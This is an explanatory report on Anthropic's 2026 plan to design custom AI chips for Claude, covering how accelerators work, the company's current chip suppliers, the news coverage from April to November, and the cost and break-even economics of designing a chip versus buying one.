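# Anthropic's plan to design its own AI chips, from the Reuters report of April 2026

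## What is an AI chip, and whose chips does Anthropic use?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. On April 9, 2026, Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own AI chips, the processors that run models like Claude. The company had not yet chosen a design or assembled a team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* (2026). On August 5, Mullick (2026) reported in *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude* that Anthropic had confirmed the project and was recruiting engineers, without saying when a first chip might be ready. For now, Claude runs on chips designed by other companies.

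An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. A language model consists mostly of matrices. The numbers in them, called weights, hold what the model learned in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix takes 100 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. The multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so a chip can do many thousands of them at once. An ordinary computer's central processor has at most a few hundred cores, made for varied, step-by-step work. On an AI chip, much of the silicon goes to simple multiplying units that work side by side.

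Models need many of these chips because training them takes so much arithmetic. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Training takes about three times as many per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. Training on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token times 10¹³ tokens, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years for that. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days if they shared the work perfectly. (These are round figures for illustration, not Claude's.) In practice they would take longer because the chips have to keep exchanging results, so a large cluster also needs a very fast network.

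### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as Claude's answer to a customer's question. In training, the chips process huge batches of text at once, which keeps their multiplying units busy. In inference, the model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Suppose the 100 billion weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second. One pass through the weights then takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single token takes half a millisecond. With only one user, the multiplying units would be idle almost all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering dozens of requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them. Chip designers reduce it by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed right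 beside the processor.

Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) takes these figures from the company's S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The research spending may include a good deal of inference, because some models are trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is itself inference, and a score for each attempt guides the changes to the model's weights. This matters for the chip plan because *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes the planned chip as one for inference.

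### From Google's design to Claude: the path of a TPU

Several companies usually help make a chip like this. The customer specifies what it should compute, how much memory it needs and how it should connect to nearby chips. A design partner turns that specification into detailed plans a factory can use. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, produces the processor, and a memory maker supplies the HBM. The chips then go into a data center with enough power and cooling, most often run by a cloud company that rents out computing by the hour or by long contract.

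Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, goes through all of these steps before it runs Claude. Google decides what the chip should do and designs it with Broadcom, an American chip company. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors dated April 6, describes a long-term agreement for Broadcom to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and a second agreement, lasting until 2031 at the latest, that covers networking and other parts for Google's server racks. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures the processors, according to Fortune (2025). The HBM comes from a small group of specialist companies. The main ones worldwide are SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Google installs the finished TPUs in racks and rents them to customers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers spread a copy of Claude's weights over a group of TPUs, which compute the answer to a customer's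 question token by token.

Anthropic is about to change how its chips are deployed and housed. From 2027 it will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom (the industry measures large installations by the electric power they draw). In April the companies were still talking to "operational and financial partners" about the deployment. Anthropic is also taking on part of the work of housing the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program named Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them.

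A problem at any point along such a path can spoil the chip. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Microsoft dropped AMD as a supplier after one generation, the MI300X of 2023, because of unreliable Samsung memory and poor software. Microsoft then skipped AMD's next two generations.

Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all have foundries manufacture their processors, and Anthropic would do the same unless it built its own factory. Of the companies discussed here, only Samsung designs processors, manufactures them in its own plants, and also works as a foundry for other companies.

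### The chips Claude runs on

When the Reuters report appeared, Anthropic was using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs both to train Claude and to run it. Anthropic (2026) had named the three chip families three days earlier, when it announced the Broadcom deal.

Google designed the TPU for its own use and first offered it to cloud customers in 2018. In October 2025, Anthropic placed an order that gave it access to as many as one million TPUs. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, the order suggests that Google now wants to sell TPU capacity widely and compete with Nvidia. Other companies can rent TPUs too, so the design is not exclusive to Anthropic.

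Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, designs Trainium. Amazon mounts the chips on its own boards and racks in its own data centers, where customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can use them (Fortune, 2025). Amazon released Inferentia, a chip named for inference, in 2019 and Trainium a year later. Despite Trainium's name, Anthropic says it uses over one million Trainium2 chips both to train Claude and to serve it. Anthropic started using Trainium later than TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, on which it trained earlier versions of Claude, according to Semafor. It is now one of Trainium's largest users. Perloff, in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers*, reports that OpenAI has also committed to renting large amounts of Trainium, and that better software is attracting smaller developers.

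Nvidia's chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally made for drawing images but turned out to suit matrix arithmetic well. Nvidia designs these general-purpose chips for the whole market and sells them to any buyer the law allows, whereas the TPU and Trainium are custom chips, each ordered by one company for its own data centers. Custom chips are also called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or custom silicon. Anthropic gets most of its access to Nvidia's GPUs through other companies that own them, including Elon Musk's SpaceX since May 2026, as Forlini notes.

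A fourth family of chips has joined the list since the Reuters report. On July 22, 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series, beginning in the first half of 2027. AMD also disclosed that Anthropic was already using an earlier chip, the MI355X. Like Nvidia, AMD sells to anyone. It sells through server makers including HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, and OpenAI is also a customer.

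### One model on several kinds of chip

A program written for one family of these chips will not run on another without changes, because each family has its own instructions, memory arrangement and way of linking chips together. A compiler translates the model's mathematics into instructions for a particular chip. Kernels are short programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as that chip allows. Some of this software can serve several families. Lockwood, who collects Anthropic's disclosures about its systems, notes that the company appears to use JAX, a Google programming library with compilers for more than one kind of chip. Kernels mostly need separate work for each family.

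An AI chip's speed depends heavily on the software it runs. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford University group, tested AMD's MI355X on one demanding step in training a model from Llama, Meta's family of freely available models. AMD's own kernel library reached 30% of the best known speed for that step, and PyTorch, the most common software for building models, reached 24%.

AI may be reducing this burden. SemiAnalysis reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who heads its computing, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware. A model that runs on a new chip may still run slowly, which is the problem the Stanford group measured. AMD and Anthropic also announced a multiyear collaboration to tune software for AMD's GPUs, so presumably much work remained after that weekend.

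Besides running fast, Claude has to give equally good answers on every chip. Anthropic holds its versions of Claude to what it calls "strict equivalence standards", and in the summer of 2025 it failed to meet them. According to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account, one of the faults was in the TPU compiler, in an operation that picks out the most probable next tokens for the model to choose among. The previously unnoticed bug affected requests to one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. A company with a single chip family would have fewer places where such a bug could go unnoticed. Anthropic intends to keep using its four current chip families, so a chip of its own would add another compiler and another set of kernels to maintain.

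Anthropic considers the trouble worthwhile. It says it can match each job to the chip that suits it best, giving customers better performance and a more resilient service. In the S-1 it also claims lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier, and credits a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that took years to build and decides which chips do which work. The resilience claim is easy to believe, at least when a fault or shortage affects only one chip family. The performance and cost claims are harder to judge, because Anthropic made them in a prospectus and in announcements with its suppliers, and the announcements give no measurements. Trainium2 is one concrete example of matching a chip to a job. SemiAnalysis judges that it lags Nvidia's systems in many ways but offers more memory bandwidth for its total cost, which suits Anthropic's heavy use of reinforcement learning.

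### What "its own chip" can mean

Trainium2 also shows how loosely people can use the phrase "its own chip". SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing it, and even writes that it "is converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". But Amazon owns the design, decides what to build and rents the chips to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic was already setting requirements for a supplier's chip, the lightest form of involvement, well before the Reuters report.

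A customer can also order a variant of a chip already on the market. Meta, for example, has ordered a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). The basic design remains AMD's, but the chip is tailored to Meta's work.

A company can also specify a new chip and share the design work with a partner, as Google does with Broadcom for the TPU. OpenAI also worked with Broadcom to develop Jalapeño, a chip it presented in June 2026. In these arrangements, the customer may provide little more than a specification, or it may design most of the circuits and leave the partner to prepare them for the foundry.

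The most independent approach is for a company to design the whole chip in house, as Nvidia and AMD largely do, and deal directly with the foundry. Even then, it usually licenses some ready-made design blocks from other firms, and it still buys memory and manufacturing.

Anthropic's plan lies somewhere in the upper part of this range. In *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 quotes the company as saying that its team will design custom chips for Claude by co-design, which means developing the chip and the models together so that each fits the other. The article also describes job advertisements for people in chip design and in verification, the checking of a design before manufacture. Applicants must have personally taken a chip through tape-out, when the finished design goes to the foundry. Anthropic would hardly need such people if it only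 wanted to advise its suppliers. But the advertisements would fit a team working with a design partner as well as one working alone, and Anthropic has not said which it intends or named a foundry. The Wallstreetcn article also cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Anthropic has approached Samsung about manufacturing the chip.

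## What did Reuters report in April 2026, and what has happened since?

News of the approach to Samsung came out in July, almost three months after the first, much more tentative report about the project. On April 9, Cherney and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* that Anthropic was exploring designing its own chips. They cited three unnamed people, two with knowledge of the matter and one briefed on Anthropic's plans. All three said the plans were at an early stage and the company might still decide only to buy chips.

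Three sources are reasonable support for the claim that Anthropic was considering designing its own chips. Only one of them told Reuters that the company had not yet committed to a specific design or put together a dedicated team. The claim about the team is weaker because Cherney and Seetharaman did not disclose whether that source worked at Anthropic, and an outsider could easily be wrong about who was doing what inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to comment, so nothing in the report about the chip came from the company on the record.

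### The background in April

Reuters linked the exploration to a shortage of AI chips, to which Anthropic and its rivals were responding. It is unclear whether the sources gave this as Anthropic's reason or the reporters supplied it. Anthropic's later job advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, gives capability, cost and reliability as the reasons. The shortage may still have played a part, but the advertisement does not give it as a reason.

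Reuters also pointed to the growing demand for Claude. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current pace, and companies often calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. Both revenue figures come from Anthropic's April 6 announcement of its deal with Google and Broadcom. Anthropic also wrote there that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

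At least one retelling mistook the run-rate for money already earned. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips* (2026) opens with an AI-generated summary stating that Claude "generated over $30 billion in revenue in 2026". By April 9, the year was only a little over three months old. Three months at $2.5 billion each would have brought in $7.5 billion, and the company was earning less than $2.5 billion a month when the year began.

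Through its deal with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic was committing to several gigawatts of another company's chips in the same week that Reuters described it as considering its own, so deciding only to buy chips was a realistic outcome. Reuters added that Meta and OpenAI were making similar efforts, and cited people in the industry who put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at around $500 million. Several later articles about Anthropic repeat that figure, but it is an estimate for advanced AI chips in general, not Anthropic's budget.

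### Talks with Samsung

Within three months of the Reuters report, Anthropic had hired Clive Chan, an engineer who had helped build OpenAI's chip program. In *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, Constantin (2026) says this hire is what had changed since April.

In May, Anthropic announced a funding round in which Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took part as infrastructure partners. It wrote that the three companies' technology was important to the world's supply of memory, storage and "logic chips", which compute rather than store data. Only Samsung among the three also works as a foundry, so some South Korean publications took the phrase to mean that it might manufacture chips for Anthropic, according to Wccftech, which considered the comment a tenuous basis for this. The three companies also supply the memory that every AI chip needs, which is enough to explain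 why Anthropic wanted them as partners.

Much better evidence of the plan came on July 2, when The Information published Qianer Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. It cited three people with direct knowledge of the project, who said that Anthropic had begun early-stage work on a chip and had held talks with Samsung as a possible manufacturer. Reuters had described Anthropic as still considering whether to design one. (SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) places The Information's report in early June, but links to an article dated July 2.)

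According to Constantin's summary of The Information's report, Anthropic had not yet decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or where it would fit in a server, and might still give up the project. Without denying the talks, Anthropic told the technology site TechCrunch that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its computing, and that it had nothing to add about Samsung.

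Reports of the talks became more definite within days, without much new evidence. On July 3, 박 (2026) reported in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometer manufacturing process, one of the most advanced that foundries offer. Eleven days later, Zafar (2026) repeated in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* a claim by the Korean publication NewsWorks that Samsung had won the order.

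NewsWorks based its claim on industry sources and an insider. The industry sources reasoned that Samsung was likely to get the work because it was the only one of Anthropic's infrastructure partners with a suitable foundry. This repeats the argument from the May announcement, but Anthropic could use a foundry that had not invested in it, such as TSMC. The insider said that Samsung's foundry division had decided to produce Anthropic's chips. If true, that would show that Samsung wanted the order, but not that Anthropic had placed one. Only twelve days earlier, The Information's three sources had described a project without a settled purpose, and a foundry can hardly schedule production of a chip before its purpose is settled.

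### The confirmation of August 5

On August 5 a spokesperson told Business Insider that Anthropic was building an in-house team to design custom chips for Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, this was the first time the company had publicly acknowledged the effort. The spokesperson said that co-design would let Claude run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need".

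Anthropic presented the chip as an addition to the ones it already uses. It said it would continue its "multi-chip approach" and that hardware from Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central. Techzine's *Anthropic builds its own chip team for Claude* also reports that nothing would change immediately. The company gave no timeline and did not say whether it meant to manufacture the chips itself, as Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages* notes.

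The job advertisements give more detail than the statement. In one for silicon engineers, last published on August 9, Anthropic (2026) offered between $320,000 and $485,000 a year for work in San Francisco, New York or Seattle. It was looking for people in eight areas, including front-end design (describing the chip's logic in code), physical design (laying out the circuits on the silicon), verification and packaging. Each new engineer would be one of "a small number of people covering a large surface" and would have to make important decisions without a large organization to fall back on.

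These advertisements also show that the team will work with outside firms. In the advertisement for a program manager, Anthropic writes that it has "decided to take design authority" over its hardware, which presumably means that it will have the final say over the design. It also describes the program as deliberately "partner-heavy". The manager would direct design partners, sellers of ready-made design blocks, a foundry, and companies that package and test finished chips. The engineers' tasks include handing over versions of the design to a design partner at regular intervals. Google and Broadcom share the work on the TPU in a similar way.

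Anthropic wants its manager to direct an outside foundry, so it does not intend to manufacture the chips itself, a question the spokesperson left open. The Next Web therefore overstated Anthropic's control when it described the future chip as an option that the company "controls entirely". Anthropic would control what the chip is meant to do and much of how it does it, but outside firms would do a good part of the design work and all of the manufacturing.

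The program was still young when Anthropic wrote the advertisements, with "no process to inherit". The manager's job would begin with defining the architecture, the basic plan of the chip, and continue through tape-out to mass production. The manager would also compare candidate suppliers and see that a choice was made. Anthropic had evidently not yet chosen all its partners, whatever it had discussed with Samsung.

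### How well the April report held up

In August, Anthropic was still looking for people in eight basic areas of chip design, which supports the single-source claim in the Reuters report that it had no dedicated team in April. Hiring a team for its own chip was a new step, but Anthropic may already have had chip expertise in April. In the engineers' advertisement, it writes that it already works with its suppliers "from the chip level up", and Amazon's Trainium2 is an example of this.

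The main claim, that Anthropic was exploring the idea, also held up. Reuters reported in April that Anthropic was thinking about building a chip and might drop the idea. In August, Anthropic announced a decision that, if Reuters's sources were right, it had not yet made in April. Headlines saying the company had "confirmed" the earlier reports therefore considerably understated the news.

The Next Web's article on the confirmation leaves out some of the uncertainty in the April report. It states as fact that no dedicated team existed in April, although this came from one unnamed person, and it doesn't mention that Anthropic might have ended up only buying chips. Neither change is badly misleading, since the claim about the team was probably true and Anthropic did decide to design its own chips. But they make the project look more settled in April than it was.

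### The hire from Google

On August 21, Anthropic said that Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom chip program, was joining its compute team. Salek ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of the chip, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Benzinga's *Google's Chip Veteran Just Joined Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had also worked at Nvidia and came to Anthropic from the investment firm Cerberus Capital Management.

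Salek reports to James Bradbury, whom Benzinga describes as head of compute. Bloomberg places Salek on the compute team but does not call him the leader of the chip project. Still, few people have taken a custom AI chip through as many generations as Salek has, and hiring one of them would be expensive if Anthropic did not mean to pursue the plan. Bloomberg writes of a push by Anthropic into "making its own semiconductors", but an outside foundry would do the manufacturing, so this can only mean designing them. Bloomberg also repeats the reason Reuters suggested in April, that custom chips could help the company cope with shortages, as well as letting it fit the designs to its needs.

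### An unconfirmed specification

Detailed figures for the chip appeared in October. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (October 8, 2026, in Hungarian) and Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* (October 12) agree on the main ones. Both report that Samsung will manufacture the chip on its 2-nanometer process and that Broadcom will handle the design and implementation. The first production run would be about 200,000 chips. Each would draw up to about 1,300 watts, perform 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), and have 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM. The smaller amount would hold a model with 100 gigabytes of weights and leave room for the requests the chip is working on.

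If the figures are right, the first run would be small by Anthropic's standards. Two hundred thousand chips at 1,300 watts each would draw 260 megawatts, before counting networking and cooling. Anthropic has arranged more than thirteen times as much TPU capacity, 3.5 gigawatts, through Broadcom. Design & Reuse also calls the number of chips low, because custom chip projects typically produce millions. It infers that Anthropic is testing whether the project is viable. A test would make sense for a first chip, which needs its own networking, racks, power supply and cooling.

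However, the figures may be unreliable. Design & Reuse attributes them only to "the latest report" and writes that Samsung "may be on the verge" of winning the order. HardverFokusz.hu omits this hedge and presents the project as fact. Neither cites Anthropic, Samsung or Broadcom.

The combination of Samsung and Broadcom is at least plausible. On July 25, Samsung announced a contract worth more than $200 billion to make chips for Broadcom through 2030, mainly on 2-nanometer and more advanced processes (Fortune, 2026). If Broadcom were Anthropic's design partner, it would already have a manufacturing agreement with Samsung. But anyone who had read about that contract and the early July talks could have guessed the same combination, so the contract is weak evidence that the October report is true.

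The division of labor in the October report only partly matches Anthropic's job advertisements. Anthropic wants design authority, but according to the report Broadcom is designing the chip. Both could be right if Anthropic writes the specification and designs some of the circuits, and Broadcom does the rest. The timing is harder to reconcile, because in August Anthropic was still hiring people to define the architecture and choose the suppliers. By October it could well have chosen partners and set a target for the chip's speed, but such early targets often change before tape-out.

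### The team in November

On November 3, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* discussed how much of an advantage Claude can give the company in designing its own chips. A day later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reported that the 15-person team was using Claude in the design work. Anthropic's engineers estimate that this could let them design chips faster than Nvidia or AMD, though they have not measured it on comparable projects.

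Fifteen people is very few for this work, an average of fewer than two for each of the eight areas in the August advertisement. The number fits Anthropic's description of a small team that relies on outside firms, and it is a further reason to expect the design partner to do much of the detailed work. Anthropic had gone from advertising for a team to having one within three months. Neither EconoTimes nor Anthropic's August advertisement gave a date for a first chip.

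### Inference, training or both?

Journalists disagree about what the chip is for. At the beginning of July, The Information's sources said that Anthropic had not decided. Four days later, in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, a commentary for the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, Liu (2026) interpreted the plan as an attempt to make inference cheaper rather than to build the fastest possible chip. On August 5, SiliconANGLE called an inference chip likely. By August 7, Martindale was describing the chips in a headline, without qualification, as "custom AI inference chips" meant to bypass Nvidia's GPUs, although Anthropic had just said that Nvidia's hardware would remain central. On the day Anthropic confirmed the plan, however, Erard (2026) wrote in *Anthropic confirma que planea crear sus propios chips de IA para Claude* that the chips would be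 for both training and running Claude.

SiliconANGLE gives two reasons for its view: OpenAI's Jalapeño is an inference chip, and inference is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense. The second reason does not fit Anthropic well, since Downing reports that most of the company's spending on computing goes to research and development. But the argument still partly applies, because a chip that made inference cheaper could also save money on reinforcement learning.

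Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, and they mildly suggest that the chip is meant for inference. The spokesperson talked about making Claude run faster for customers. In both advertisements, Anthropic names its inference team among those that will work with the chip designers, and it doesn't name a training team in either. The October figures would also suggest inference if they were reliable. Eight-bit whole numbers can take only 256 values, which is often precise enough to run a finished model, while training usually needs formats that can represent very small changes to the weights. However, a chip can support several formats, and the October report gives the speed for only one.

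The first generation, at least, is therefore probably an inference chip. It could also be used for other work, just as Trainium2 has been used for more than training. Anthropic has said only that the chips are for Claude.

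## When does designing a chip cost less than buying one?

Anthropic would first have to recover the cost of designing its own chip, roughly half a billion dollars by the industry figure in the Reuters report. Cherney and Seetharaman attribute this cost to employing skilled engineers and making sure that manufacturing produces no defects. These are largely fixed costs, which a company pays once whether the foundry makes a thousand chips or a million. The company pays extra to manufacture each chip, add its memory and install it.

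Anthropic can easily afford half a billion dollars. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It is harder to say whether Anthropic would get the money back.

### What the half billion may leave out

Fifteen engineers at the top of the salary range that Anthropic advertised, $485,000, would together earn about $7.3 million a year. Even 150 engineers at that salary would earn only about $220 million over three years, so most of a half-billion-dollar budget would have to go to outside firms or to other kinds of work. Reuters gives no breakdown, so the budget may or may not include the following costs.

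Chip engineers license design software from a few suppliers, such as Synopsys and Cadence, and need powerful computers to simulate the chip before the foundry makes it. They also license ready-made components, such as the circuits that connect the processor to its HBM. The finished chip needs its own compiler and kernels. A hundred software engineers for this work, at $400,000 each, would cost $40 million a year for as long as the chip was in use.

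If verification misses a serious mistake, the company may have to pay for a second manufacturing attempt. A foundry prints circuits using a set of patterned plates called masks, and a new set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. The corrected chips also take months to make. Because Nvidia and other sellers keep releasing better chips, a company that wants to keep using its own designs soon has to pay to design another generation.

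Suppose Anthropic spent $0.5 billion on a first design, the same again on tools, licenses, software and a second attempt, and another $0.5 billion on the next generation. The total would be $1.5 billion. (This is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's budget.)

### The break-even calculation

The break-even point depends on the fixed cost and on how much cheaper the new chip makes each unit of work. Suppose a company moves work that would have cost it X dollars on bought chips, and the new chip saves a fraction s of that. It saves s × X in total, and it breaks even when this equals the fixed cost F:

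X = F / s

If the new chip has a fixed cost of $0.5 billion and saves 20%, the company must move $2.5 billion of spending to it to break even. If the fixed cost is $1.5 billion and the saving is 10%, the company must move $15 billion.

A cheaper chip reduces only part of the cost of computing, which also includes buildings, electricity and networking. If chips make up half of the total cost, a chip that is 40% cheaper reduces that total by 20%.

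Delay can reduce the saving, because the price of bought computing keeps falling. Suppose a company designs a chip that does for $80 what a bought chip does for $100, but it arrives a year late, when the bought computing costs $85. The saving falls from 20% to about 6%, so the company must move $8.5 billion of spending to its own chip, instead of $2.5 billion, to recover the design cost. Delay can also shorten the chip's useful life. If the design costs $1.5 billion and moving $6 billion of spending a year saves $0.6 billion, three years of use would repay the design, but two would not.

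Idle chips have a similar effect, since the owner pays for them whether they work or not. If the $80 chip does only 90% of the work planned for it, the same work costs about $89, and the saving falls to 11%. At 80% of the planned work, there is no saving. A company can cut back on chips it rents by the hour, but it cannot return its own chips once it has ordered them.

| Illustration | Fixed cost | Saving | Spending to move |
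|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap design, large saving | $0.5 billion | 20% | $2.5 billion |
| The same, with 10% of the planned work missing | $0.5 billion | 11% | $4.5 billion |
| The same, a year late, after bought computing has become 15% cheaper | $0.5 billion | 6% | $8.5 billion |
| Expensive design, small saving | $1.5 billion | 10% | $15 billion |
| The same, with 10% of the planned work missing | $1.5 billion | none | never breaks even |

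### How much Anthropic spends on computing

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2023 total was less than the industry's figure of half a billion dollars for designing one chip, so designing its own would have made no financial sense. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends half a billion dollars on computing in less than five days.

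An inference chip could take over only some of this work. Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, and other coverage of the S-1 supports this. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the total bill as $8.95 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. That is about 27% of the total, if most of the $2.4 billion went to computing. Kahn also writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, but this exceeds the entire computing bill, so the figure probably includes researchers' pay and other expenses.

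If serving customers still took 27% of the total, it would cost about $10.7 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If the new chip took over a quarter of that work, or $2.7 billion a year, the $0.5 billion design with a 20% saving would pay for itself in about eleven months. The $1.5 billion design with a 10% saving would take more than five years, by which time much better chips would be on sale. But if Anthropic's spending kept growing about fourfold a year, as it has been, and the chip kept its share of the work, the $1.5 billion design would break even in just over two years. Anthropic would then have to install several times as many chips in the second year as in the first.

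The unconfirmed October report described a small first run of 260 megawatts of chips. At an assumed $10 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity, those chips would replace about $2.6 billion of spending a year, or $10.4 billion over four years. That is more than enough for the cheap design but too little for the expensive one.

### Inference inside research

An inference chip may suit much more than 27% of the total work, because the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning also count as inference. Learning from each token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation would seem to be the smaller part of reinforcement learning, at about a quarter of the arithmetic.

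But the multiplying units are often idle during generation. If the chips do arithmetic one-sixth as fast during generation as during learning, generation takes six units of time for every three spent on learning, or two-thirds of the total. The one-sixth is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the model and the length of the attempts. Testing models and producing artificial training text are also inference.

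Without the $2.4 billion for customers, the first-half bill was about $6.5 billion. If half of that went to inference, the work suited to the chip, including customer work, would come to about $5.7 billion, or 63% of the full bill. Half is only a guess, but it illustrates how Anthropic could use the chip for much more than serving paying customers. Chips would also be less likely to sit idle, because spare ones could generate attempts for research at night, when customers send fewer requests.

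### How much of the suppliers' margin could Anthropic keep?

Much of the possible saving is the chip seller's markup. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its fiscal year 2025, which ended in January 2025, so a product it sold for $100 had direct production costs of about $25. A company with its own design could in theory get similar chips for about $25 each, plus the cost of designing them.

A design partner would take a share of the saving. If Anthropic bought finished chips from the partner, it would pay $50 for each $25 of production cost at a gross margin of 50%, or $75 at a margin of two-thirds. Broadcom's chip division reported a gross margin of slightly more than two-thirds in 2025, but its management told investors that custom AI chips earned lower margins than its other products. A Broadcom customer might therefore save somewhat more than 25% on the chip, or perhaps 13% or more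 on the whole system if chips make up half the cost.

This assumes that Anthropic's chip would do as much work as Nvidia's for the same production cost. If a $75 chip did a quarter less work than a $100 one, the saving would disappear. A chip fitted closely to Claude might do more work for its cost, which would increase the saving.

Anthropic could keep more of the margin by buying manufacturing, packaging and testing directly and paying the partner only for its design work. It may plan to do this, since it has advertised for a program manager who would direct the firms that do this work. But a company that buys directly bears the loss when too many chips in a batch are faulty. Anthropic has not disclosed any terms, and Broadcom's role in the project is unconfirmed.

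Comparing Anthropic's chip with Nvidia's GPUs, as Martindale's headline does, makes the savings look largest. Anthropic can already avoid Nvidia's margin by using TPUs and Trainium. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 on Nvidia's chips, $70 on TPUs and $63 on Anthropic's own chip. The new chip would be 37% cheaper than Nvidia's but only 10% cheaper than the TPU, and the break-even calculation should use the 10% for any work that could run on TPUs.

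Broadcom already earns a margin on Anthropic's TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the S-1, lists about $161 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. If Anthropic had its own chip made through Broadcom, it would still pay Broadcom's margin and mainly save whatever Google charges for the TPU design.

### Paying for computing during a shortage

A chip that saved nothing per unit of work could still be worth having if Anthropic could not otherwise get enough computing. According to Franzen, Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half its total computing bill. The amended S-1, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), describes this capacity as significantly more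 expensive than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic gives it as a main reason why a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third.

Anthropic does not state how much extra it paid. If short-term capacity cost 30% more, the extra came to about $1.15 billion in three months, more than twice the industry's figure for designing a chip. A shortage can also cost a company sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, and if it had to turn customers away, it lost more than the price of the missing chips. (The $1.70 is an average that includes research spending, so the revenue from one more dollar of capacity could be higher or lower.)

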